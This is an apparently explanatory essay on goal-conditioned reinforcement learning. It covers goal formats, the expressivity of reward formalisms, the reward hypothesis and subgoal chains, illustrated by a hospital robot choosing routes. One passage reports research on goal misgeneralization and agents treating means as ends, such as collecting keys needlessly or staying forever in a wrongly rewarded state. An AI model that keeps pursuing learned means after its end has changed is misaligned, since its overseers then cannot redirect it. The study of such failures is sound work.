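# Goal Formats and the Changes of End a Conditioned Policy Can Follow

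## What a goal-conditioned policy is and what its goal input can change

A goal-conditioned policy is a trained controller, usually a neural network, that takes a description of its goal as one of its inputs. An ordinary controller is trained for a single objective and has to be retrained for a different one. With a goal-conditioned policy, the user changes the input instead, for example by giving a robot arm new coordinates for a block or giving a household robot a new sentence. The user can change only what the input can describe, and training has already fixed the rest of the robot's behaviour.

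### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the system is in a *state* s, which for a robot might be its own position and the positions of nearby objects. It takes an *action* a, such as turning its wheels, which leads to a new state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trajectory*. A *reward function* r(s, a) scores each step, and the *return* is the sum of those scores over the run, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where a discount factor γ just below one makes later steps count for less. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return.

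A conditioned policy adds one argument, π(a | s, g), where g is the *goal input*. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), sets out the usual formal version, which has a set of allowed goals, a probability distribution from which training draws them, and a function φ that maps each state to the goal it achieves. For a robot that pushes a block, φ keeps the block's coordinates and drops everything else. The reward is one when φ of the new state lies within a small distance of g, and zero otherwise. Training maximises the return averaged over the goals it draws. Anything φ drops therefore cannot affect whether the robot has reached its goal, and goals that the distribution never produces play no part in training.

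The *end* is what someone wants the policy to bring about, including how it may do so. Formally, it is a ranking of possible behaviours from better to worse. A *goal format* is the set of allowed goal inputs and what each one means. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly distinguish the form of a goal from its content, and note that a goal language may be too limited to express the behaviours its user cares about.

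### Three routes to a kitchen

Suppose a hospital robot can reach the kitchen by three routes, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed and on quiet.

| Route | Speed | Quiet | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 | 0 | passes through a ward |
| R2 | 4 | 4 | |
| R3 | 0 | 10 | |

The staff want the robot to be quick during the day and quiet at night, and some nights they want it to stay out of the ward altogether. If g is the position of the kitchen, g is the same for all of these ends, because every route finishes in the kitchen.

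Among other formats, a target state or goal image specifies the situation in which the run should finish. A return target specifies the total score the run should earn. Objective weights set how much each objective counts, such as 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for quiet. Successor-feature weights do the same for state features, such as closeness to a bed, whose future totals the policy has learned to predict. A formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, can require the robot to reach the kitchen and never enter the ward. A natural-language command states the end in ordinary words, such as "go to the kitchen, quietly".

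Richer goal formats have drawbacks too. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them as inputs to models that score a robot's progress. Language is easy to supply but can leave physical details unspecified. A goal image or a demonstration specifies those details, but someone has to prepare it, and a change of viewpoint or room layout can make it unreliable. Programmatic goals are precise as long as the software has direct access to the relevant facts about the world, which it often lacks outside a simulator.

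### Planning afresh and storing the plans

A planner works out at run time how to pursue its goal. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, built one for a point that moves between two rooms. They first trained a model to predict the next state, in compressed form, from the current state and an action. Given a goal, the planner tries out sequences of actions in the model, adds up the predicted distances from the goal, begins the sequence with the lowest total and then plans again. To make the point flee from a pursuer, they entered the pursuer's position as the goal and flipped the sign of the total, so that larger distances scored better. The planner then produced evasive movements without any retraining. However, evaluation took about 100 times as long as with policies that had learned their behaviour in advance.

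*Distillation* makes decisions faster by training a policy to imitate the choices of a slower planner, search or other teacher. The goal can remain an input to the policy. In an early example, *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a network imitates a planner's solutions and takes the whole problem as input, including the goal conditions.

He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, trained a network to imitate a planner for a robot hand that turns a cube to any requested orientation. The planner samples 1,024 candidate motions from a policy trained on human play, predicts their results with a learned world model, and picks the motion predicted to come closest to the target. To distill it, they paired each of 54,000 recorded states with 24 target orientations and stored the planner's choice for every pair, which gave 1.3 million training examples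 without any new robot time. The network takes 21.8 milliseconds per decision, which they report is seven times faster than the planner, but it is less precise. In simulation it brought the cube within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of the target in 86.7% of trials, compared with 96.1% for the planner. Within 0.4 radians, the figures were 40.6% and 72.7%.

Distillation also removes the ability to change the scoring rule, a loss that success rates don't measure. The planner receives its goal through a scoring rule that anyone can rewrite. If someone adds a penalty for spinning the cube fast, the next search takes it into account. The distilled network accepts a target orientation but not a scoring rule, and its 1.3 million training examples were all generated with the same rule. Given a new target, it selects a different stored motion, but it would need new training to reach the same target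 more gently.

Planners that use a learned world model are also limited by its training data. In *AnyGoal* (2026), a model trained on recordings of a block being pushed failed when the task changed to avoiding the block, even though this required only familiar two-dimensional movement. The model may have learned the habits of whoever pushed the block instead of the effects of the actions.

### What the goal input leaves fixed

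Many conditioned policies learn without a planner, by imitating relabelled experience. The method takes recorded runs, labels each state with an outcome that the run reached later, and trains a network to predict the action from the state and the label. A run that ended in the laundry then becomes an example of how to reach the laundry, whatever the robot was after at the time. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show what an ideal learner gets from this. Writing e for the outcome, the policy is

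π(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) · β(a | s).

Here β is the mixture of behaviour in the recordings, and Q is the discounted probability that outcome e follows the action. If two actions lead to e equally well, Q is the same for both, and the policy keeps the proportions they had in the data. If 70 of every 100 recorded trips to the kitchen took R1, and the discount is too small for a late arrival to matter, a policy given the kitchen as its goal will take R1 about 70% of the time, both at noon and at midnight.

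When a policy is trained on reward, the reward and discount determine which route it takes. With a stronger discount, arriving earlier earns a higher return, so the policy learns to take R1, the fastest route. The night staff still have no value of g that would change the route.

Relabelling can also make a policy worse, because β averages over everything the robot was trying to do. In a small example with two tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the new policy did 13% worse than the policies that supplied its data. They prove that more data or a larger network cannot fix this.

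Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, measure what a goal input leaves out. They compare the ideal policy, which has the full goal G, with one that has only an encoded version Z, and split the gap into two terms. The first is modelling error, which better training can shrink. The second is I(A; G | S, Z), the information the full goal would still add about the right action A once the state S and the code Z are known. This second term does not shrink even with infinite data and perfect optimisation.

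Their example is a walker on the integer line that can step left or right. Suppose Z holds only the distance to the goal. A goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right both give Z = 1, so a policy can only guess which way to step. If the two goals are equally likely, Z lacks exactly one bit of the information needed to choose. The distance is still enough to compute the value of every state, so a designer who checked only the value estimates would find nothing wrong. The hospital case has the same structure if G stands for the whole end and Z for the goal input, because "kitchen, fast" and "kitchen, quiet" have the same code.

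### Means that outlast their end

Psychologists test for this kind of rigidity by teaching a rat to do something for food, letting it eat its fill so that the food becomes less desirable, and watching whether it continues. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that the rat should stop if its behavior is goal-directed but continue if it is habitual, because the action itself has not lost its value. A conditioned policy can pass this test for changes expressed in g but fail it for other changes.

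Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about this because a system may keep pursuing the means it learned for an old end after the end has changed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful it can be to confuse means with ends. In its three-state example, the agent must pass through a penalized state to reach a rare and valuable one. If the penalized state is mistakenly rewarded even slightly as an end, the best policy under that mistaken reward stays there forever and gets the lowest possible average true reward.

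The effects measured in working systems are milder. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid where a key opened a door. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though it reached its goal in 98.9% of them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then another. After the second round, the agents were still drawn to features of the first shape, even when the second shape lacked them.

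But Brown and Young changed the goal by further training, while a user of a conditioned policy changes it through the input. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) tested this second kind of change by swapping an agent's goal partway through an episode in 500 simple tasks, which had never happened in its training. The agent then scored almost exactly as well as when it started afresh with a fixed goal. Its goal format could state all the new goals, so the result doesn't show what happens to the parts of an end that never appear in g.

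### Three limits

A policy may fail to follow a new end because the format cannot state it, because training never covered that input, or because the robot lacks the skill to carry it out. If g holds only the kitchen's position, no input will send the hospital robot along R3. If g can name a route but every training run used R1, the policy accepts "R3" as an input but was never trained to follow it. If the robot sets off along R3 and gets stuck at a heavy door, it lacks the skill to get through, and no goal input can supply that skill.

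Sobal and colleagues encountered the first limit when they set up the pursuit task. They had to leave out four of their policies because a policy that takes a state to reach cannot be given a state to avoid. A fifth policy, also goal-conditioned, took a direction in a learned map of the states as its input. Reversing that direction made it flee, though less effectively than the planner.

The second limit appeared when the data no longer included any run that passed through the door between the two rooms. A point in the other room was still a valid goal input, but the four goal-reaching policies' success at reaching it fell from 86–96% to 8–26%. The planner dropped from 80% to 34%, and the direction-following policy stayed at 100%, so the harm from a gap in the data depends heavily on what the policy learned from the rest. Coverage can also thin out gradually. In *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026),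 a robot arm that places a mug on a plate fails more often the farther the plate is from its positions in the training data.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of missing skill in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. On 50 simulated tasks, one of the tested models moved its gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of episodes, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the task in 30.4%. Moving close to the right object is a lenient test of whether the model interpreted the instruction correctly, because it ignores where the object should go and how.

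The StellarEdge AI Technical Team (2026), in *Auriga Technical Report*, gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra 210 episodes across 42 simulated manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in 76.2% of them when it could move objects directly along a path of its choosing, and in 22.5% when it had to drive the robot arm through the benchmark's standard controls. Some of that gap may come from the lower reasoning setting used with the standard controls. But the same model reached 59.2% with the arm once the team gave it better measurements, a preview of each motion and checks during execution. With the standard controls, it had usually picked the right object and destination, and the arm then missed the grasp by a few millimetres or hit the rim of a container.

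## Listing the changes to be followed and testing a format against them

Before comparing goal formats, it helps to list the changes of end the policy will have to follow once it is in use. Most of them fall into six kinds.

| Kind of change | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| A new destination | Go to the laundry instead of the kitchen |
| Something forbidden on the way | Go to the kitchen, but stay out of the ward |
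| A new trade-off between known objectives | Tonight, quiet matters four times as much as speed |
| A required order or repetition | Collect the trays first, or go back and forth between kitchen and pharmacy all night |
| A limit on an amount or a risk | Make at most two minutes of noise, or enter the ward on at most one night in 100 |
| An objective that training never named | Keep off freshly mopped floors |

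Real requests often mix these kinds. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles as an example of an objective that is hard to write as a reward. This objective combines a repetition with a prohibition, and the two belong on separate lines of the list because a format may accept one without the other.

An entry is easiest to test if it ranks two behaviours. "Quiet at night", for example, becomes "R3 above R1 at night, R1 above R3 by day". If no change of input reverses the ranking, the policy cannot follow the listed change. Whether an objective counts as new depends on what the policy has learned. Keeping off mopped floors is an ordinary prohibition for a robot that learned to avoid any area marked on its map, but a new objective for one that learned only about speed and quiet.

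### Checking the inputs

The next step is to look for an input that states each end on the list. Some ends may have none. For example, a format that takes only a position has no value that means "stay out of the ward". This fault is easy to notice because the user has nothing to enter.

Two different ends may also share one input, as "kitchen, fast" and "kitchen, quiet" share the kitchen's coordinates. Comparing the listed ends in pairs will reveal this problem, but a log of successful deliveries will not, because the robot still accepts the input and arrives.

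An input can also specify more than the user meant. A photograph of the kitchen at noon shows where to go, but it also shows the lights on and the chairs in their places, and a robot that tries to match the whole picture may treat a correct arrival at midnight as a failure. Likewise, if the staff set the weight on quiet to 0.8 just to keep the robot off R1, they have also decided how much delay it should accept for every further gain in quiet. One way to check for this problem is to vary a detail the user does not care about and see whether the input now ranks the behaviours differently.

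### Ends as rankings of policies

A formal version of this test comes from Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They separate the environment from the objective. An environment E consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the probabilities of starting in each. An objective ranks all the policies in that environment from better to worse, with ties allowed. A *formalism* is a way of writing objectives, such as reward functions or temporal logic, and Ord_X(E) is the set of rankings that formalism X can produce in E. X is at least as expressive as Y if

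Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every environment E.

An end that no input expresses is then a ranking outside the set. If two ends share an input, that input produces at most one of their rankings. An input that specifies too much produces a strict preference where the user is indifferent.

Checking only whether an objective ranks the right policy first is too easy a test. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, some *Markov reward*, a reward that depends only on the latest transition, makes it optimal. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the objective also has to rank the flawed ones correctly. A reward might score a perfect run along R2 highest and still score a dash through the ward above an R2 run that scrapes a door frame. A half-trained robot could then settle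 on the route through the ward.

### Three rankings and the formalisms that cannot express them

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, which gives 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism with itself. For every pair, they proved whether the first can express everything the second can. One small environment and one ranking are enough to prove that the first cannot.

One of their counterexamples, which they adapted from earlier work, defeats Markov rewards. In a hospital version, the robot shuttles between the kitchen and the pharmacy, which two corridors, a and b, connect. It starts at either end with equal probability. The staff want it to go out by one corridor and come back by the other, and they don't mind which is which. Write π_ab for the policy that takes a from the kitchen and b from the pharmacy, and so on for the others. The staff's ranking is

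π_ab ~ π_ba ≻ π_aa ~ π_bb.

The policies π_ab and π_aa differ only in how the robot leaves the pharmacy. To rank π_ab higher, the reward for leaving by b must exceed the reward for leaving by a. But π_ba and π_bb also differ only in how the robot leaves the pharmacy, and to rank π_ba higher, the reward for a must exceed the reward for b. No Markov reward function can meet both conditions, because the better corridor depends on the previous trip and a Markov reward does not. A *reward machine*, which switches between reward functions based on a small memory, can meet both by storing the last corridor. A temporal-logic formula can also require the corridors to alternate.

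Temporal logic cannot express some rankings that rewards express easily. A formula is either true or false of a run, and the formalism ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. On a map where nothing happens by chance, every route therefore scores one or zero. A formula can rank R1 above the other two routes, or R1 and R2 above R3, but it cannot rank R1 above R2 and R2 above R3. A format may therefore be unable to express a simple preference for speed even if it can express every prohibition on the list.

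Limits on risk can defeat even a very general kind of score. Suppose the staff want the robot to stay out of the ward on at least 99 nights in 100 and care about nothing beyond that. Let f assign any number at all to each whole run, and rank policies by the average of f. Always staying out should beat always going in, so f(out) > f(in). Always staying out should also tie with staying out on exactly 99% of nights, so

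f(out) = 0.99 f(out) + 0.01 f(in).

This holds only if f(out) = f(in), which contradicts the first condition. Subramani and colleagues use a threshold of one half, but the algebra is the same. Applying the threshold after averaging instead of before solves the problem.

The table gives a ranking that defeats each of six formalisms.

| Formalism | Score for a policy | A ranking it cannot express |
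|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Alternating corridors above using the same one |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run | One route above another when both lead to the same final state for good |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | Fast above medium above slow |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum, with rewards that depend on a small memory | Never entering the ward above any constant chance of entering per step, with all such chances tied |
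| Any score for whole runs | Expected score | Keeping a risk below a threshold, with no preference beyond it |
| A function of the expected Markov return | The function's value | Policies that sometimes use each of three corridors, all tied, above policies that never use one of them |

The reward-machine row depends on the task running forever. If the robot has even a tiny constant chance of entering the ward at each step, it will eventually enter. Discounting makes late entries count for almost nothing, so as the chance shrinks, the robot's score approaches that of a robot that never enters. A formula that forbids entry gives a score of 0 to the robot that eventually enters and 1 to the robot that never does.

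Each of five formalisms can express a ranking that the other four cannot: limit average reward, temporal logic, reward machines, functions of the expected Markov return, and regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term for how the policy spreads its choices among actions. The choice of formalism therefore depends on which changes are on the list.

### Why the most expressive formalisms are hard to train on

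Some formalisms in the comparison can express almost everything. One lists the ranking of all policies, so it can express any ranking, but to use it someone would already have to know how every policy ranks. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms can be optimised in general, though they did not study this.

Much of the difficulty comes from when the learner gets its reward. Standard algorithms improve a policy using a reward for each step. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) explains that when the objective is a formal specification, the reward usually depends on the whole trajectory and does not split into rewards for single states and actions. If the robot learns only at dawn that its night patrol broke a rule, it has to work out which of thousands of moves caused the violation.

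A learner could treat the entire history as its state, but the number of histories grows exponentially. With four actions available at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion action sequences after 20 steps.

Some of the proofs also rely on resources that no computer has. One shows that applying a function to the total return is as expressive as giving every whole run its own score. It works by choosing rewards so that every run has a different return, which requires real numbers of unlimited precision. Another result requires a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, or four million functions for a map with 1,000 states and four actions.

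Training can still be possible with a more expressive format. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, break a task into a tree of subtasks, using a formalism more expressive than linear temporal logic. The tree also supplies a training curriculum and frequent rewards based on how strongly a run satisfies the specification. They tested the method on six specifications, in discrete and continuous environments. Skalse and Abate point out that specialised algorithms exist for many objectives beyond Markov rewards. They also sketch a general approach for objectives that combine several expected returns through a smooth function, in which training can follow the slope of the combined score.

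### Whether a single reward is enough

Most training still uses a Markov reward, so it matters how much such a reward leaves out. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further and proposes that intelligence itself can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of its examples is a kitchen robot that would need many abilities to maximise cleanliness well. The paper also holds that one reward can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this and argues for keeping several rewards separate.

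Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, made the question precise enough to prove results about. They distinguished the task someone has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the learner, and considered three forms of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each form, they found tasks that no Markov reward can convey. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the robot's position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always up, down, left or right) better than all the others.

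Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient procedure for checking whether a given set has a suitable reward. It computes how often the acceptable policies visit each state, does the same for policies that differ from them by one action, and searches for a reward that separates the two groups. The procedure requires a finite environment whose workings are fully known.

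Skalse and Abate then examined three classes of task that people often want. If there are several objectives, a Markov reward can express only a weighted sum of them. It also cannot express the usual forms of risk aversion. For example, a risk-averse person might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Such a preference can be described by a curved function of the total reward, under which large gains count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any discount factor of at least one half, no new Markov reward has a total that matches such a function on all possible trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how many points the robot already has, which a Markov reward does not record.

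Their third class concerns what the robot *could* do, as in "always be able to return to the start". A designer with a complete map of the hospital can penalise the robot for entering any place from which it could not get back to its charger. Those penalties would be wrong in a building with different doors, and no single ordinary reward is right for every building.

The most careful defence of the reward hypothesis is that of Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over whole histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent it if and only if five axioms hold:

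- *Completeness*: any two gambles are comparable, even if they tie.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C ties with B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between zero and one, which may depend on that step.

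The first four guarantee a numerical score for whole histories, and the fifth allows that score to be split into rewards for single steps. The discount on these rewards may vary from step to step, which Subramani and colleagues do not allow.

Adding information to the state answers many of the counterexamples. The corridor task violates only the fifth axiom, because the best corridor to take now depends on the last one taken. Including the last corridor in the state fixes this. Similarly, a robot that has to be careful with risk can keep a record of its points so far. In such cases the state is missing information, and a designer who sees the problem before training can add it.

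Limits on averages are harder to dismiss, because they violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example, and the three routes provide another. Suppose the robot should be as fast as possible while its average quiet score stays at 4 or more. R2, with a quiet score of 4, is then better than R1, which scores 0. But if the robot takes R3 on half of its trips, taking R1 on the rest averages 5 for speed and 5 for quiet, while taking R2 averages 2 and 7. Both combinations respect the limit and the one with R1 is faster, so the preference reverses.

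Bowling and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. But a hospital may well have a limit on average noise, and then the reversal is what it wants. If the staff find it absurd that quiet trips should offset noisy ones, they probably meant a limit on each trip, which is a different end and belongs on its own line of the list.

Absolute priorities violate continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Representing this preference requires two numbers compared in order, first the probability of staying safe and then the ordinary reward among equally safe options. A robot that followed this preference literally would accept any delay to reduce the risk by one in a billion. If staff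 would not accept that, their preference for safety is very strong but not absolute, and a large penalty represents their end better.

Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward cannot represent a goal when someone considers its outcomes impossible to compare, and recommends staying open to other languages for goals. The rankings of Subramani and colleagues have the same restriction, since any two policies must be either ordered or tied.

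*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. The hypothesis concerns whether a suitable reward exists, but the user of a trained policy needs an input that selects that reward. Neither side addresses this problem, which someone choosing a goal format also faces.

### What a trained policy can state

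A formalism includes every objective that anyone could write in it. A conditioned policy is limited to the objectives in its goal format. If G is the set of inputs and ≽_g is the ranking that input g states, then

{≽_g : g ∈ G} ⊆ Ord_X(E).

The results for a formalism are therefore an upper bound on the goals that a policy trained with it can be given, and the real set is usually far smaller. The three routes can be ranked in six ways without ties. A Markov reward can produce all six, for example by giving different rewards for spots that only one route passes. A weight that trades off speed against quiet produces four of them and never ranks R2 first. The kitchen's position produces none if the robot gets the same reward no matter when it arrives, because all the routes tie.

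The gap is widest for objectives that were not specified in training. "Keep off freshly mopped floors" is easy to write as a Markov reward, with a penalty for every wet tile the robot enters. But if the user can only set a weight between speed and quiet, they cannot specify that penalty, even though the formalism used in training can express it.

A single environment is enough to show that a formalism cannot express a kind of ranking, so the negative results may not apply to the hospital. If corridor b were closed, for instance, the alternation problem would disappear. For a small, fully known map, the procedure of Abel and colleagues can determine whether a suitable reward exists. But they also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. An input that correctly states an end in one hospital may therefore need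 checking again when the robot moves to another.

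## Target states and goal images

The simplest goal format names a state that the run should reach, or the part of that state that the function φ keeps. The goal must be something φ can compute from the state at a single moment, but it need not be a place. Liu and colleagues list the rotation of a pen in a robot hand and the running speed of a simulated cheetah among commonly used goals.

### Rewards for arrival

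The usual reward is one when φ(s′) is within a tolerance ε of g and zero otherwise, where s′ is the state after the action. Some versions instead subtract a point for every step before the policy reaches the goal, as in *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control* (2023), so faster runs score higher. Both rewards depend on a yes-or-no test of one state.

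An untrained robot rarely passes that test. If it wanders around the hospital for an hour without finding the kitchen, every reward is zero and it learns nothing. One remedy is to reward it for being closer to the goal, with r = −d(φ(s′), g) for some distance d, but Liu and colleagues point out that this can trap it. If the kitchen is behind a wall and the way in starts at the far end of the corridor, the robot has to move away from the kitchen before it can get there, and with the distance reward it can get stuck at the wall.

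Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes rewards more frequent without using distances. The robot tries to reach g and records the run. For a step t of that run, the algorithm then picks a goal that the robot actually reached later. In the notation of *GCHR* (2025), it chooses from

{φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T},

where T is the last step. It replaces g with the new goal, recomputes the reward and trains on the result. In the most common version, according to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), the algorithm does this for 80% of the examples in each training batch.

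Suppose the hospital robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the laundry 50 steps later. The run gets no reward because it missed the kitchen, but it is a successful example of reaching the laundry. Every shorter stretch of the run is also a successful example of reaching the place where that stretch ends. Pairing each step with every later state gives 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 examples from one failed run. Relabelled imitation copies the mixture of behaviour in its recordings, but hindsight replay learns values from the recomputed rewards. If the recordings contain a fast and a slow way to the laundry, a policy trained with hindsight replay can learn to prefer the fast one.

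Relabelling cannot make up for places the robot never visits. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* notes that the chance of reaching a distant goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance from the starting point. If the desired goals are far away, the robot keeps learning about other goals instead.

A newer family of methods does without the tolerance ε. Hamm (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, uses one called contrastive reinforcement learning. A network receives a state, an action and a candidate future state, and learns to tell whether the candidate came later in the same run or from elsewhere in the data. For a goal g, the ideal network's score is

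f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

Here p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of being at g later, and p(g) is how common g is overall. Since p(g) does not depend on the action, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to bring the robot to g soon. Every recorded state serves as a training example, and nobody has to write a reward.

These methods make it easy to give a policy new destinations, because the input has the same meaning for every goal. In *GR-VIP* (2026), a robot that had learned to line itself up with a docking station received goal images for four other targets that did not appear in its demonstrations. Each image showed where the robot should stand relative to the target. Without further training, its final position errors were a few millimetres in 12 trials from a metre away, at three approach angles.

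### Ends that no target state can express

A formula in Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, shows how small a part of the possible rewards this format covers. On a map with finitely many states, let M(s, a, x) be the expected discounted number of visits to state x after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The value of the action under any reward R that depends on the state is

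Q_R(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) R(x).

A reward is a list with one number per state. A target state g is a reward with a one at g and zeros everywhere else, or a small cluster of ones if there is a tolerance. On a map with 1,000 squares, the user can choose among 1,000 such lists, but the changes the hospital staff want require other lists.

| End | What the reward would need |
|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen but stay out of the ward | A one at the kitchen and negative numbers throughout the ward |
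| Go to the kitchen quietly | A penalty on every square in proportion to the noise made there |
| Go to either of two storerooms | Ones in two separate places |
| Collect the trays, then go to the kitchen | Different numbers before and after the robot has the trays |

R1, R2 and R3 still share the same input when the goal is a list of numbers with a one at the kitchen and zeros elsewhere. A user who could set every number in the list would avoid much of this limit, and successor-feature weights allow this in a compressed form.

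Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a goal state with a region of states. Infinitely many arrangements satisfy "red ball in front of blue cube", and they can look completely different. A target state with a tolerance covers only arrangements close to the one specified. To express this goal as a target state, the user has to choose one arrangement, and the robot may then move a ball that was already in an acceptable place.

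### Adding history to the state

The state can also include facts about the path. Suppose φ returns the robot's position and a flag that records whether it has entered the ward on this run. The goal (kitchen, no) then distinguishes R1 from the other two routes. Hindsight relabelling still works, since every recorded run that stayed out of the ward becomes an example of reaching its last position with the flag at "no". A second flag, for whether the robot has the trays, lets a goal require the robot to arrive with them.

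But the designer has to choose these flags before training, so they cover only the prohibitions and orders someone foresaw. They also multiply the situations the policy has to learn. Ten yes-or-no flags turn 1,000 positions into 1,024,000 combinations, and a policy is unreliable on combinations its data barely covers.

Amounts are harder to specify. If the state includes a running total of noise, the staff can ask for (kitchen, 90 seconds of noise), but a run with only 60 seconds then counts as a failure. Changing the test to "at most 90 seconds" fixes this, but the staff still can't express a trade-off, such as accepting ten more seconds of noise to save five minutes. They could also set a limit too low for any route to meet.

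A target with a flag also doesn't rank the outcomes that miss it. If a blocked corridor forces the robot into the ward, the flag cannot go back to "no", so (kitchen, no) is out of reach and anything the robot does next earns zero. The staff would still want the meals delivered. A penalty for entering the ward would preserve that preference, unlike a yes-or-no test at the end of the run.

A more general target is a stretch of history. Jeen built a version of this to cope with noisy or missing sensor readings, not to control routes. Memory networks compress the last L observations and actions, and the method predicts how likely one such stretch is to lead to another. Using it to specify a route would have two drawbacks. If the robot passed through the ward more than L steps before reaching the kitchen, the visit would fall outside the final stretch. The user would also have to supply a whole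 stretch of movement just to specify that the robot should visit the ward.

### Chains of subgoals

A user can also keep the same state and send several targets in turn. To get the robot onto R3, the staff could first send it to a point that only R3 passes through and then to the kitchen. This needs no retraining, and it can express order or repetition. For example, a short program that alternates between the kitchen and the pharmacy makes the robot patrol all night.

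But each leg of the trip is still a target state, which doesn't restrict how the robot gets there. It could cut through the ward on its way to the first waypoint. Extra waypoints narrow the gaps, but each one commits the robot to a place that may not matter to the staff. Someone also has to settle the trade-off between speed and quiet before choosing the waypoints. In effect, the end is specified in the planner that issues the targets rather than in the policy, so the changes of end that a chain of targets can follow depend on the planner.

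*SAGE* (2025) is an example of what a system needs when its targets are images. For training, it cuts demonstration videos into segments and uses the last frame of each as a subgoal. At run time, it retrieves a real picture for a task it has seen before and uses an image-editing system to produce one for a new task. It also has to detect when to switch to the next subgoal. It treats a subgoal as reached when the predicted actions stop changing much, which could also happen if the robot is stuck.

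Hamm compared policies given one image of the finished scene with policies given a chain of subgoal images, either one or roughly two per skill. A simulated robot arm worked with a drawer, a small block and a large cylinder on five tasks, three of which combined two skills, such as pushing the cylinder aside and then opening the drawer. The subgoals came directly from the simulator, so planning errors could not affect the results.

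| Image goals | Whole task completed | Single subgoal reached on its own |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole task | 73% | – |
| One per skill | 54% | 74% |
| About two per skill | 52% | 81% |

Most of the loss comes from multiplying the success rates of successive subgoals. A robot that reaches each subgoal 74% of the time reaches two in a row about 55% of the time (0.74² ≈ 0.55). At 81% each, it reaches three in a row about 53% of the time. These averages cover only two trained policies, and Hamm's confidence intervals for whole-task success extend about 17 to 26 percentage points either way.

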